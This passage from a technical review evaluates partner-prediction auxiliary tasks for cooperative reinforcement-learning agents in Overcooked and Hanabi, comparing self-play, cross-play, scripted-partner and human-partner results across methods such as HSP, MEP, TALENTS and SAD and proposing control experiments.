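The agents also took short tests that Ruhdorfer adapted from work by Knott, Carroll and colleagues. The tests had 54 variants for Asymmetric Advantages and 58 for Many Orders, and fell into three categories. State tests put the agent in an unusual situation, such as holding a dish when the pot needs an onion. In partner tests, the agent must respond to what the other cook is doing, for example by moving aside for someone carrying soup. In memory tests, it must notice over several steps that its partner is behaving strangely, for example by standing still with a finished soup. The table gives the percentage of tests passed.

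| Agent | Asymmetric Advantages: state | Partner | Memory | Many Orders: state | Partner | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.7 | 35.3 | 34.0 | 10.8 | 57.0 | 39.9 |
| Event | 26.4 | 28.7 | 31.3 | 12.2 | 51.0 | 20.9 |
| Event-action | 29.6 | 9.0 | 29.7 | 16.4 | 51.0 | 9.5 |
| All-three | 27.4 | 22.9 | 40.5 | 7.4 | 44.9 | 0.0 |
| Random actions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.3 | 0.0 |

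The agents differed little on the state tests. The predicting agents did worse on the partner tests on both layouts, although the Many Orders version seems uninformative, since an agent acting at random passed more often than any of them.

In the memory tests, where partner prediction might be expected to help most, the all-three agent had the best result on Asymmetric Advantages, by 6.5 percentage points. On Many Orders, however, the pass rate fell with each added task, from 39.9% for the ordinary agent to zero for the all-three agent. As with the tomato-only script, the predicting agents did badly when their partner stopped contributing.

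The last test used a simulated human, also from Knott and colleagues. This planning program works through a list of kitchen tasks and sometimes pauses, as people do. Ruhdorfer used 20 versions with different habits and tested each in both player positions. The ± figures show how much the scores varied.

| Agent | Asymmetric Advantages | Many Orders |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 188.3 ± 5.2 | 171.8 ± 8.8 |
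| Event | 183.3 ± 18.8 | 87.4 ± 79.8 |
| Event-action | 143.1 ± 11.4 | 87.0 ± 87.5 |
| All-three | 210.2 ± 14.2 | 76.6 ± 77.9 |

The all-three agent again did best on Asymmetric Advantages and worst on Many Orders. Results on Many Orders were very uneven, with ± figures about as large as the averages. If those figures are standard deviations, roughly half the results may have been near zero and the rest around twice the average. The predicting agents would then have matched the ordinary agent about half the time and failed almost completely otherwise. Ruhdorfer likewise concludes that they did well only in certain cases. The cause could be the seat, the version of the simulated human or the random seed.

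### Possible explanations

The Many Orders results best fit Ruhdorfer's explanation that prediction tasks bias an agent towards its training partner. Agents that predicted more about their partners coped less well with a partner that stood still, and all the predicting agents did much worse than the ordinary agent with a partner that never delivered. An agent that has learned to rely on its partner's deliveries would fail this way.

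On Asymmetric Advantages, the all-three agent also seems to have become better at cooking. It scored highly with the ordinary agent, the onion script and the simulated human, none of which it had trained with, so overspecialisation cannot account for these scores. The agent may have become better at its usual job while remaining unable to do its partner's job.

The predicting agents' extra layers and training schedule are harder to rule out as causes of the lower cross-play scores. Scores fell most between the ordinary agent and the event agent, which differ in layers, schedule and prediction loss. The all-three agent only adds two prediction tasks to the event agent, and mean cross-play scores rose from 174.4 to 177.3 on Asymmetric Advantages and from 48.3 to 75.2 on Many Orders.

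This comparison is evidence against the idea that every additional prediction task makes an agent worse with new partners. The schedule could still have caused much of the initial fall. Holding one agent fixed for several rounds gives the other time to adapt to its current quirks, much as fixed partners did in Cui and colleagues' work on Hanabi. The schedule also changes how many updates each network receives for a given number of games, which could raise or lower its self-play score.

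The cross-play tables have no error bars, so chance is another possible explanation. Averaging over 100 games gives a fairly precise score for two particular agents, but it doesn't show what they would score if they were trained again. The robustness tests used five random seeds, but these probably repeated the tests rather than the training, because the results show a similar spread for an agent that Yu and colleagues had already trained and released.

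Scores can vary widely between training runs. On the Coordination Ring layout, Gessler and colleagues found that pairs of ordinary agents averaged 96 points in cross-play, with a standard deviation of 72. On Asymmetric Advantages, their ten ordinary agents all scored about 278 in self-play, far above the 187.7 in Ruhdorfer's thesis. The two projects used different implementations, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, Ruhdorfer's ordinary agent may have settled on an unusually poor strategy, in which case a better run would have made the benefit of prediction look smaller.

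Chance is an unlikely explanation for the self-play result but a plausible one for the cross-play result. If the four kinds of agent were equally good and their runs independent, their self-play scores would rise in this order on both layouts about once in 576 attempts, and the ordinary agent would have the highest mean cross-play score on both layouts about once in 16. The self-play evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because Ruhdorfer tried other combinations of tasks first and kept these three as the most promising.

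### Controls that would separate the explanations

Training two more agents would show how much of the effect comes from the prediction loss. One would have the ordinary network but update one partner at a time. The other would also update one partner at a time and would have the extra layers, with every prediction weight λ kept at zero.

| Agent | One partner updated at a time | Extra layers | Prediction loss |
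|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | no | no |
| Schedule control | yes | no | no |
| λ = 0 control | yes | yes | no |
| Predicting | yes | yes | yes |

Each row adds one feature to the row above. The prediction loss would be the likely cause of the higher self-play and lower cross-play scores if they appeared only in the last row, but not if the λ = 0 control already had them. A further version could predict randomly shuffled labels, to test whether the agent has to learn about its partner or whether any extra training signal has the same effect.

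In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) kept the prediction layers separate from the layers that choose actions. Their agent predicted the next state of the game from its memory and its own action, but chose the action from memory alone. Removing the prediction task therefore left the action layers unchanged but clearly lowered cross-play scores. Because the agent had trained with varied partners and kitchens, the result does not show whether prediction helps or harms an agent with one training partner.

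To separate competence from specialisation, researchers could save copies of each agent throughout training and compare those with equal self-play scores. For example, they could take an ordinary agent and a predicting agent that both score 190 in self-play, then test each with the same group of new partners. A lower score for the predicting agent would suggest that it relied more on its training partner. But the two copies may come from different stages of training, and an agent stopped early has had less time to specialise. A better test would compare the agents at many points, matching them by both self-play score and amount of training.

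These comparisons all need several independent training runs for each kind of agent, with error bars calculated across runs. They should also pair predicting agents from separate runs, which Ruhdorfer's self-play study did not do. If an all-three agent scored 308 with its own partner and about the same with all-three agents from other runs, it would have learned something reproducible. A much lower score with agents from other runs would suggest that it had learned habits specific to its own run.

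Every agent should play with the same new partners and from both starting positions. In Overcooked, *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) swaps the starting positions every other game. Reporting results separately for each position would also show whether an agent delivers soup well from the left but never from the right.

Finally, researchers could add partner prediction to self-play with the varied starting states that Gessler and colleagues used. Those states would need to include kitchens where finished soup is waiting and the usual deliverer is doing something else. If prediction no longer lowered cross-play scores, the earlier drop probably came from a lack of practice in such situations. If the scores still fell, the agent was probably relying too heavily on what it had learned about its partner.

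## Partner prediction with a varied population of partners

An Overcooked agent whose partner always delivers the soup may never learn to deliver it. Training with many different partners makes the agent learn this, because some of them will leave the soup in the pot. It also changes the prediction task by giving the agent a reason to work out which kind of partner it is playing with. Ruhdorfer tested whether partner prediction helps agents that train with a population of partners by adding the same three prediction tasks to their training.

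### Building the population

Best-response training has two stages. Designers first train a population of partners, π₁ to πₙ, and freeze them. They then train one new agent, π, to get the highest average score with the whole population:

max (1/n) [ J(π, π₁) + J(π, π₂) + … + J(π, πₙ) ]

The partners stop learning in the second stage, so the new agent cannot develop a private code with them and has to adapt to what they already do.

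How well this prepares the agent for new partners depends on how much the training partners differ. The simplest method, fictitious co-play (FCP), trains self-play agents from several random seeds and saves a copy of each at the start, middle and end of training. The population therefore includes both beginners and experts, but Ruhdorfer points out that different seeds may still produce agents that play similarly.

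Maximum-entropy population-based training (MEP) rewards the partners for varied behaviour. Let π̄ be the average of all their policies. The population trains to maximise

Σₜ E[ R(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π̄(· | sₜ)) ]

R is the game reward, α is a weight, and H is the entropy of the average policy, which is highest when every action is equally likely. Suppose two cooks can go left or right. If both always go left, the entropy is zero. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, the average policy is 50% each way and the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. But the entropy is also 0.69 if each cook chooses at random, so the bonus can reward erratic partners as well as partners with different plans.

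Hidden-utility self-play (HSP), which Yu and colleagues developed, gives partners private preferences. They had noticed that people playing Overcooked often favour certain events, such as picking up tomatoes, even when something else would earn more. In each HSP training pair, one cook has a private reward that its partner cannot see:

R_ω = ω₁φ₁ + ω₂φ₂ + … + ωₘφₘ

Each φ records whether a particular game event has just happened, and each ω is a randomly chosen weight. A cook with a high weight for tomatoes will keep fetching them, and one with a negative weight for deliveries may leave finished soup in the pot. HSP keeps the most varied half of these cooks and fills the rest of the population with MEP partners. This takes a lot of training, since Yu and colleagues had to train 54 partners for each kitchen before they could train the final agent.

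HSP partners have preferences about game events, and one of the three prediction tasks is to predict a partner's next event. An agent that trains with these partners should therefore do better at that task if it learns what each one prefers.

Freezing the partners also means that the predicting agents no longer need to take turns learning, as they did in the self-play study. The alternating schedule therefore can't explain a difference in scores, though the extra network layers still could.

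### Cross-play on Asymmetric Advantages

Ruhdorfer trained MEP and HSP agents with each combination of prediction tasks and paired them all with each other. The only agent Ruhdorfer did not train was the plain HSP agent, which Yu and colleagues had trained and released. It had learned with their population of partners, which was not available for training the other agents.

The thesis describes its mean cross-play scores as averages over both seats, but on Asymmetric Advantages they match the average for one seat only. The last column of the table gives the average over both seats, calculated from the thesis's scores for individual pairings.

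| Agent | Self-play | Mean cross-play, as reported | Mean cross-play, both seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSP, released | 377.4 | 389.2 | 400.2 |
| HSP, event | 387.0 | 415.7 | 403.0 |
| HSP, event-action | 442.8 | 438.0 | 427.3 |
| HSP, all-three | 391.4 | 415.0 | 409.8 |
| MEP | 422.8 | 426.4 | 424.4 |
| MEP, event | 435.0 | 415.5 | 423.7 |
| MEP, event-action | 454.8 | 422.1 | 432.7 |
| MEP, all-three | 448.4 | 432.4 | 433.5 |

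In the reported figures, prediction raised HSP's mean cross-play score by 26 to 49 points, but two of the three MEP agents with prediction scored lower than plain MEP. Counting both seats makes the results more consistent but the gains smaller. The HSP agents gained 3, 27 and 10 points. The MEP event agent lost about a point, and the other two MEP agents gained 8 and 9 points, which is less than half a soup per game.

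The MEP comparison is fairer than the HSP one, because the plain HSP agent had a different training population. But six of the eight agents in the test group were predicting agents, and most of them had trained with related populations. The released HSP agent was the closest to a truly new partner. When paired with it, plain MEP scored 401.9 and the three predicting MEP agents scored 400.1, 416.0 and 415.5.

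Even the small gains differ from the self-play results on this layout, where every predicting agent had a lower mean cross-play score than the ordinary agent. Ruhdorfer's explanation is that prediction biases an agent towards its training partners, which helps with new partners if the training partners are varied enough. The scores fit that explanation, but the two studies also used different training schedules, and each result comes from a single trained agent.

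### A failed run on Many Orders

On Many Orders, the released HSP agent did far better than any of the predicting agents. To find out whether its training population was the reason, Ruhdorfer trained a new plain HSP agent with the population the predicting agents had used. The new agent's self-play score was almost the same as the released agent's, but its mean cross-play score was about 90 points lower. With the simulated human, the new agent scored 116.4, compared with 333.4 for the released agent.

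The reported averages for this layout don't match the individual pairings for either seat or for both, so the table gives both versions.

| Agent | Self-play | Mean cross-play, as reported | Mean cross-play, from pairings | Simulated human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP, released | 375.9 | 356.6 | 357.9 | 333.4 |
| HSP, retrained | 376.1 | 267.1 | – | 116.4 |
| HSP, event | 199.4 | 250.3 | 289.8 | 116.4 |
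| HSP, event-action | 209.0 | 283.3 | 288.7 | 120.8 |
| HSP, all-three | 168.9 | 260.6 | 267.2 | 185.0 |
| MEP | 0.0 | 185.0 | 198.2 | 15.5 |
| MEP, event | 0.0 | 254.2 | 194.7 | 14.8 |
| MEP, event-action | 187.1 | 181.7 | 258.9 | 185.4 |
| MEP, all-three | 227.6 | 271.5 | 282.6 | 195.8 |

Ruhdorfer argues that the retrained agent is the fairer baseline and that prediction improves on it. On the reported averages, only the event-action agent scores higher, with 283.3 against 267.1. The results by pairing favor prediction more, with two agents about 22 points ahead and the third level. But the thesis gives no pairings for the retrained agent, so its average may cover a different set of partners. All these differences are much smaller than the 90-point gap between two plain HSP agents trained with different populations.

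The self-play scores here are evidence against prediction. The retrained agent scored 376.1 with a copy of itself, while the three predicting HSP agents scored between 169 and 209. In the self-play study, however, prediction raised the self-play score on both layouts.

The gains look much larger for MEP, but plain MEP had failed on this layout, scoring nothing when paired with itself. It averaged 28 points with the script that put tomatoes in pots without delivering soup and 181 with the script that delivered, and it scored 347.9 with the released HSP agent. It had apparently learned to fill pots but seldom to deliver the soup, so it depended on a partner that did, and two copies would leave the soup in the pots.

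The MEP agent that predicted only game events also scored nothing when paired with itself. The two MEP agents that predicted actions did learn to deliver. Prediction may have helped them, perhaps by giving the network a useful training signal when rewards were rare. With one run of each agent, the difference could also be luck. Ruhdorfer knew of no earlier method that did very well on one of these layouts and badly on another, which also suggests that the plain MEP run was unusual.

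### The effects of prediction and variety

Tests with scripted partners give the clearest comparison of the two changes, because every agent played with the same scripts. In the thesis, prediction raised MEP's average from 204.7 to as much as 307.2, nearly equal to the released HSP agent's 309.9. Ruhdorfer concludes that prediction makes up for most of what MEP loses by not training with biased partners.

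| Training partners | Asymmetric Advantages: no prediction | All three tasks | Many Orders: no prediction | All three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 151.8 | 199.9 | 140.3 | 99.6 |
| MEP population | 304.9 | 321.8 | 104.6 | 292.7 |
| HSP population | 334.1 | 334.7 | 285.8 | 279.5 |

On Asymmetric Advantages, replacing one partner with an MEP population added 153 points. Adding all three prediction tasks helped less as the training partners became more varied, with gains of 48 points in self-play, 17 with the MEP population and less than one with the HSP population. Training with a varied population also solved the problem of the cook who never delivers. Plain MEP scored 313.8 with the onion-only script on the left, where the self-play agents had scored almost nothing.

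Nearly all of MEP's improvement therefore came from Many Orders, where the plain agent had failed. This is good evidence that one trained agent was much better than another, but it only weakly supports the idea that prediction can replace biased partners.

Some of the scripted scores are also doubtful. Plain MEP and the MEP event agent have identical scores, to the decimal, in four of eight cases, and the released HSP agent and the all-three HSP agent share three scores. These are probably copying errors. Correcting them could change these agents' averages, but not the scores of the two MEP agents that improved most.

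Results with the simulated human were similar on Asymmetric Advantages. Prediction raised MEP's score from 257.6 to between 270.8 and 273.8. All three HSP agents with prediction scored slightly below the released agent's 276.8.

MEP agents with partner prediction passed 77% to 82% of the memory tests on that layout, compared with 67% for plain MEP agents. But on the Many Orders version, HSP agents with partner prediction passed 22% to 59%, compared with 64% for the retrained plain agent. Ruhdorfer does not claim that prediction improves robustness in general.

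### Inferring intentions to choose a policy

In these experiments, the agent could ignore what it had learned about its partner. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) instead use predictions directly to decide how the agent will play. They argue that a single best-response agent tends to settle on one general-purpose way of playing, even when adapting to each partner would work better.

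They illustrate this with a signalling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters, using a code that differs from one Alice to the next. Bob gains a point for a correct guess of the number, loses a point for a wrong one, and scores zero if he passes. The game lasts 16 rounds, and Bob learns the number at the end of each round.

Suppose every one-to-one code is equally likely. A Bob who always follows one code loses 8 points on average, and a Bob who always passes gets 0. A Bob who passes on unfamiliar letters, remembers what each turned out to mean and works out the last by elimination earns about 13. But to discover this strategy, an agent has to learn to remember and to guess at the same time. Guessing without remembering is worse than always passing, so training can get stuck on always passing.

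With a small population of Alices, a single best-response Bob did about as well as Ni and colleagues' method, but it fell behind as the population grew. The method, called TBS, works as follows in Overcooked:

1. Ten pairs of agents train in self-play, with random bonus rewards for game events, much as in HSP.
2. Every pair swaps partners with every other pair. A clustering program groups the pairs that play well together.
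3. One best-response agent trains with each group.
4. A prediction network for each group learns to predict the partner's next high-level action, such as taking an onion from the pile. A further network learns from all the groups.

The measure of how well pairs A and B play together is

s(A, B) = [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ] / [ J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂) ]

A value of 1 means that the agents score as well after the swap as before it.

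When TBS is paired with a new partner, it starts with a randomly chosen policy. At each step, it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the network trained on all groups and those of each group's own network, and adds it to a running total for that group. It then uses the best-response policy for the group with the smallest total. This works because the network trained on all groups has to infer the partner's type from its behaviour, so its predictions should approach those of the matching group's network as evidence builds up.

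Ni and colleagues tested TBS in seven kitchens with ten new partners that had trained separately with their own random rewards. TBS matched or beat a single best-response agent in six kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they could see only part of the kitchen. Its average was also higher in both settings. On the hardest layout, Counter Circuit, they varied the training population from 5 to 75 agents. Both methods improved as the population grew, but TBS improved more.

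Removing either the adaptive selection or the clustering lowered scores. But an agent with several specialised policies needs some way to choose among them, so the lower score without adaptive selection doesn't show that predicting intentions is the best way. A closer comparison is with CBPR, an existing method that also chooses among specialised policies but updates its beliefs about the partner by Bayes' rule. TBS had the higher average score, but CBPR more often chose the same action as the agent that had trained with that partner.

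Ni and colleagues got similar scores with four prediction targets: lists of 44, 11 and 6 high-level actions, and the six basic moves. Predicting intended high-level actions did slightly better than predicting basic moves, probably because partners with different plans can make many of the same moves.

### Latent partner strategies

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TALENTS, a method that groups partners by their behaviour. A variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, compresses a short stretch of a partner's play into a list of numbers, z, and uses z and the current view of the kitchen to predict the partner's next several actions. A clustering algorithm then divides the values of z into types of partner.

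The same network also supplies training partners. Given a value of z from one cluster, it produces the actions that this type of partner would likely take. The agent learns a separate adjustment to its own action preferences for each type, so it can, for example, fetch plates more often when its partner rarely does.

During a game, TALENTS gives each type a weight, starting with equal weights for all K types. After each partner action, it updates the weights in two steps:

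w̃_c ∝ w_c exp(−ηℓ_c)

w_c = (1 − α) w̃_c + α/K

Here ℓ_c is the loss for predicting the action under type c, and η sets how quickly the agent learns from it. The first step gives more weight to types that predicted well. The second gives every type a small share of the total weight, so no type's weight can fall to almost zero.

That small share matters if the partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two types, A and B, η is 1, and each action is four times as likely under the partner's true type. If the partner acts as type A for 100 steps and then switches to B, a method without the second step needs another 100 steps to bring the two weights level. With α at 0.02, TALENTS would favour B after three steps. Li and colleagues confirmed the general effect by replacing the partner halfway through a game. A version without the second step failed to update its belief and scored noticeably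 lower in the second half.

The TALENTS experiments used a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, three cooking stations and orders that expire. The comparison agents were a plain best response and GAMMA, which also trains with partners generated by a learned model. The table gives average scores with 12 new partners.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Plain best response |
|---|---|---|---|
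| Open | 461.0 | 418.4 | 387.0 |
| Hallway | 688.5 | 376.8 | 231.7 |
| Forced Coordination | 28.3 | 41.1 | 69.7 |
| Ring | 547.2 | 454.5 | 90.3 |
| Average | 431.3 | 322.7 | 194.7 |

TALENTS averaged more than twice the score of the plain best response, but did worst in Forced Coordination, where each cook has a fixed job. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent prepared for many kinds of partner may be worse at sticking to one role.

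An online study also paired the three agents with people, collecting data from 119 participants who each played one four-minute round with each agent. Teams scored significantly more with TALENTS than with either alternative, and participants rated it as more fluent and trustworthy than the plain best response.

The comparison with GAMMA is more useful for judging the value of inferring a partner's type, because both methods generate training partners. But TALENTS summarises longer stretches of play and chooses its generated partners by cluster, so it may also have trained with a better range of partners.

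### Predicting a partner without a population

E3T creates variety without a separate population. As *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) explains, its training partner is a mixture of the agent's own policy and a random one:

π_partner = ε π_random + (1 − ε) π_agent

If ε were 0.3, for example, each of Overcooked's six actions would have a probability of at least 0.05 at every step. The agent would then practise recovering from unexpected moves, and its prediction network would learn never to rule out an action. But this variety is limited, because random moves don't give a partner a different consistent preference, such as always choosing tomatoes over onions.

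E3T also makes its prediction an input to the agent's decision. According to *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), one network uses the partner's recent actions to predict the probability of each possible next action. A separate network uses those probabilities and the state of the kitchen to select the agent's action.

In a later paper on TALENTS, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), E3T averaged 548.7, less than TALENTS but more than the other methods, including GAMMA and a plain best response. E3T can therefore compete with methods that need a population of partners, but this comparison doesn't show how much of its result is due to its prediction network and how much to its partly random partner.

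The same paper tested PACE, which rewards an agent for taking actions that help it identify its partner. PACE scored about the same as a plain best response. The paper attributes this to one game being too short for PACE to form a reliable belief about its partner. Learning about a partner takes time that the agent could spend cooking, so it helps only if enough of the game is left to use the information.

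### Using prediction to select training partners

A theory-of-mind network can also improve training without being part of the agent. Nguyen, Le and colleagues, in *Diversifying Training Pool Predictability for Zero-shot Coordination* (2024), used one to choose the partners. While a set of self-play agents trained, an observer network learned to predict their next actions and, in one version, their intentions. It gave each saved copy of an agent a predictability score:

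σ = −(average action loss + average intention loss)

Copies that the observer predicts well score near zero. The method sorts the copies into bands by score. When its memory is full, it discards the oldest copy from the fullest band, so the population keeps a range of predictability but is weighted towards copies from later in training. A plain best-response agent then trains with that population.

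The table compares the resulting agents with those from FCP, MEP and BDP, which rewards partners for developing distinct behaviours. The human imitators are networks trained to copy people's play.

| Method | Asymmetric Advantages: self-play partners | Human imitator | Coordination Ring: self-play partners | Human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 271.3 | 229.3 | 103.4 | 88.5 |
| MEP | 273.6 | 240.7 | 111.9 | 103.9 |
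| BDP | 278.5 | 254.6 | 112.3 | 105.3 |
| Observer, actions | 293.6 | 260.9 | 120.9 | 102.8 |
| Observer, actions and intentions | 298.8 | 276.8 | 120.4 | 114.4 |

In all four tests, the version that also predicted intentions beat the best older method by 8 to 22 points. These gains come entirely from the choice of training partners, since the final agent has no prediction task.

The partners' range of predictability may not explain the improvement. A cook who always uses tomatoes and one who always uses onions can be equally predictable, so the score doesn't measure whether partners have different plans. FCP's population of 36 also included 12 agents from early in training, while Nguyen and colleagues' two populations included only seven and five. Their agents therefore spent more time with competent partners, which could account for some of the improvement.

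### Adapting without a prediction loss

Mon-Williams and colleagues, whose agents could model their partners after training on the game reward alone, also measured how many soups those agents made with six new partners in each of five kitchens. Agents with memory averaged 9.43 soups per game if they had trained with varied partners and 5.8 if they had trained with a single partner. Agents without memory averaged 1.08.

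Varied partners therefore raised the score by more than 60% without a prediction loss. This partly conflicts with Ni and colleagues' claim that a single best-response agent tends to stop adapting. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. An agent can benefit from even a rough estimate of how fast its partner works, but in the signalling game, a partly learned code helps little until the agent also learns when to pass.

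Mon-Williams and colleagues did not train a version with a prediction loss, so prediction might have raised the score further. The strongest evidence that prediction can raise scores is that cross-play scores dropped when Zhang and colleagues removed their agent's prediction task, but that task involved predicting much more than the partner's behaviour.

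## Hidden-card prediction in Hanabi

In Hanabi, training agents with an auxiliary objective of predicting whether each of their own cards was worth playing or discarding raised average cross-play scores from about 2.5 points to nearly 18, while self-play scores hardly changed. This objective requires agents to predict hidden game state. The partner's hints help, but the agent never has to predict its partner's next move, goal or beliefs.

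### The Simplified Action Decoder

*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) introduced the task and added it to a self-play method called the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). SAD addresses a conflict in training. An agent has to try random moves to discover good ones, but those moves make its deliberate signals harder to interpret.

Suppose a player has 20 possible moves and picks one at random 10% of the time. Otherwise, it gives a certain hint only in a rare situation, one that comes up 1% of the time. After seeing the hint, its partner should give that situation a probability of

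(0.01 × 0.905) / (0.01 × 0.905 + 0.99 × 0.005) = 0.65

Without the random moves, the probability would be 1. SAD removes this uncertainty during training by showing the partner both the move the agent made, which may be random, and the move it rated best. After training, the agents stop making random moves, so the two are always the same and the partner needs no extra information.

SAD agents learn by Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate how much reward will follow each possible move. For the auxiliary task, the network also gives each of the agent's cards a probability of being playable, discardable or "unknown", a label that apparently covers every card that is neither. With n cards in hand, the loss is

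L = L_Q + (1/n) Σᵢ −ln q(yᵢ)

Here L_Q is the Q-learning loss and q(yᵢ) is the probability the network gave to the true status of card i. Hu and Foerster intended the task to help agents decode their partners' moves. The agents already receive as input the probability of each card's identity, calculated from the hints and the visible cards. The network can make a reasonable prediction from these probabilities alone, but to do better it has to learn what its partner's choices imply.

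The task improved self-play only in the two-player game, where the best agent's share of perfect games rose from 52.4% to 56.1%. It lowered the average score from 23.27 to 22.78 with four players and from 22.06 to 21.47 with five. Hu and Foerster do not establish why. The cross-play results below all come from two-player games.

### Cross-play results

Hu and colleagues trained SAD agents with and without the auxiliary task, and with and without other-play, which shuffles the card colours during training. They trained twelve agents per method, varying both network design and random seed, and had every pairing play 10,000 games.

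| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The auxiliary task added about 15 points in cross-play but only 0.12 in self-play, so the agents did not simply become better at Hanabi. The task also helped when combined with other-play, which suggests the two methods partly solve different problems.

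The last column shows how much one agent can affect the average. With the auxiliary task, leaving out the worst agent raises the average from 17.65 to 21.09. Each agent takes part in 22 of the 132 pairings, so the worst agent must have averaged only about half a point with the other eleven. It was still strong in self-play, because the self-play scores varied too little for any of the twelve to have been weak. Eleven runs therefore produced compatible agents, and one produced an agent that could cooperate with none of them. With both methods, the worst agent averaged about 20.

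Wolski and colleagues point out that standard errors assume independent scores, but when every agent is paired with every other, one unusual agent affects many scores. The 15-point gain is far too large for this to matter, but the auxiliary task's 2.3-point lead over other-play could easily be due to chance.

Scores also depend on the choice of partners. Among agents trained with other-play, those with the simplest network design cooperated almost perfectly with each other, and scores fell as the networks became more complex. For a later test with people, Hu and colleagues chose an agent from Hu and Foerster's earlier work that averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in random seed. This is higher than 17.65, but the score is from a single agent chosen for its good cross-play, so it overstates how well a typical agent would do.

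### Grounded information or a shared convention

Hu and colleagues suggest that the task improves cross-play by encouraging agents to act on grounded information and confident predictions. They did not measure either directly, and other results fit only part of this explanation.

Plain SAD agents also receive the card probabilities, so access to grounded information can't explain the auxiliary task's effect. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) argues that Q-learning agents given grounded beliefs as input would still develop conventions. The auxiliary task may lead the network to use the card probabilities more, but the prediction loss also falls when the network learns its partner's conventions.

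The agents may instead cooperate because separate training runs arrive at the same convention. *Off-Belief Learning* reports how well agents trained with both other-play and the auxiliary task played with three other kinds of partner. Rank Bot, also trained with other-play, mostly uses rank hints to tell its partner to play a card. Color Bot uses colour hints similarly, and Clone Bot imitates human players. The table compares the agents trained with the auxiliary task to level-1 agents trained by off-belief learning, which take hints literally.

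| Agent | Same method | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play with auxiliary task | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |

If the first group had relied mainly on grounded information, it should have scored about as well with Color Bot as the level-1 agents did. Its score of 4.05 suggests that its success in cross-play depended heavily on a shared preference for rank hints. However, other-play alone may have caused this preference, because it penalises codes based on particular colours. To find out whether agents trained with only the auxiliary task also share a convention, researchers would have to repeat the test on them.

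The task could also make conventions more alike. Networks that all learn to represent the same categories, such as "playable" and "discardable", may be more likely to give hints similar meanings. Muglich and colleagues found signs that SAD agents' conventions are mostly about what to do with a card, which is what the auxiliary labels describe.

Caution could also account for some of the gain. *Off-Belief Learning* lists the same score of 2.52 for SAD and describes a rule that gives zero to any team that loses all three lives, so these tests probably used that rule. An agent that played fewer doubtful cards might then score much higher by surviving to the end of more games. This would support the part of Hu and colleagues' explanation about confident predictions. Counting the lives lost and the cards played successfully in each pairing would show how much of the gain came from survival.

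Finally, what agents are trained to predict may matter less than how the extra task affects training. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) achieved nearly perfect inter-seed cross-play in Hanabi by using an ordinary method with a larger bonus for varied actions. Their agents had no belief-prediction task, so a large improvement in cross-play does not by itself show that agents have learned better beliefs. A useful control would train SAD agents to predict randomly shuffled card labels.

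### The test with people

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an agent trained with both other-play and the auxiliary task, and one with the older self-play agent that had averaged 20.99. To reduce the effect of lucky deals, two people played each deck, one with each agent.

People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three and equally well on two. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% (17 of 20) with the self-play agent. Those teams kept the points they had already scored, but under the published rules they would have scored zero.

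This test does not show whether the auxiliary task helped. The self-play agent was probably trained with the task too, since Hu and Foerster's best two-player agents were, and the 13 plain SAD agents that Muglich and colleagues tested averaged only 6.26 in cross-play. If so, the main difference between the two agents was other-play. They also came from different training set-ups, and each was a single agent selected for its cross-play scores. To isolate the task's effect, people would have to play with several agents trained with it and several trained without it, with everything else the same.

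Good cross-play doesn't guarantee that people will like an agent either. *Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) cites a study by Siu and colleagues in which people strongly disliked playing Hanabi with an agent that had excellent cross-play scores, and preferred one that its designers had not optimised for cross-play.

### Beliefs about the partner's beliefs

*Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues, 2021) came closer to theory of mind in the usual sense. Its agents calculate the probabilities of their own cards and then estimate what each partner believes about its own hand. To do this, an agent assumes it holds its most likely hand and works out what the partner could infer from seeing that hand and from the hints the partner has received.

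The agents receive these beliefs as an input, so there is no auxiliary loss. They also earn a reward for reducing the distance between a partner's estimated belief and its actual cards. Giving a partner useful new information about a card therefore earns a reward immediately, even if nobody plays the card until later.

Supplying the beliefs alone did not improve on Rainbow, the standard Q-learning agent that Fuchs and colleagues used as a baseline. Rewarding informative hints raised the average score from 20.64 to 21.43 with two players and from 15.26 to 18.49 with five. A moderate reward worked best, and scores fell sharply when it was too large, perhaps because the agents spent all their information tokens describing each other's hands.

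This reward should favour grounded hints, since the agent estimates its partner's beliefs from the rules and the visible cards, and a private code would not change that estimate. This is good reason to expect better cross-play, but Fuchs and colleagues tested only self-play.

### Predicting a partner's intent

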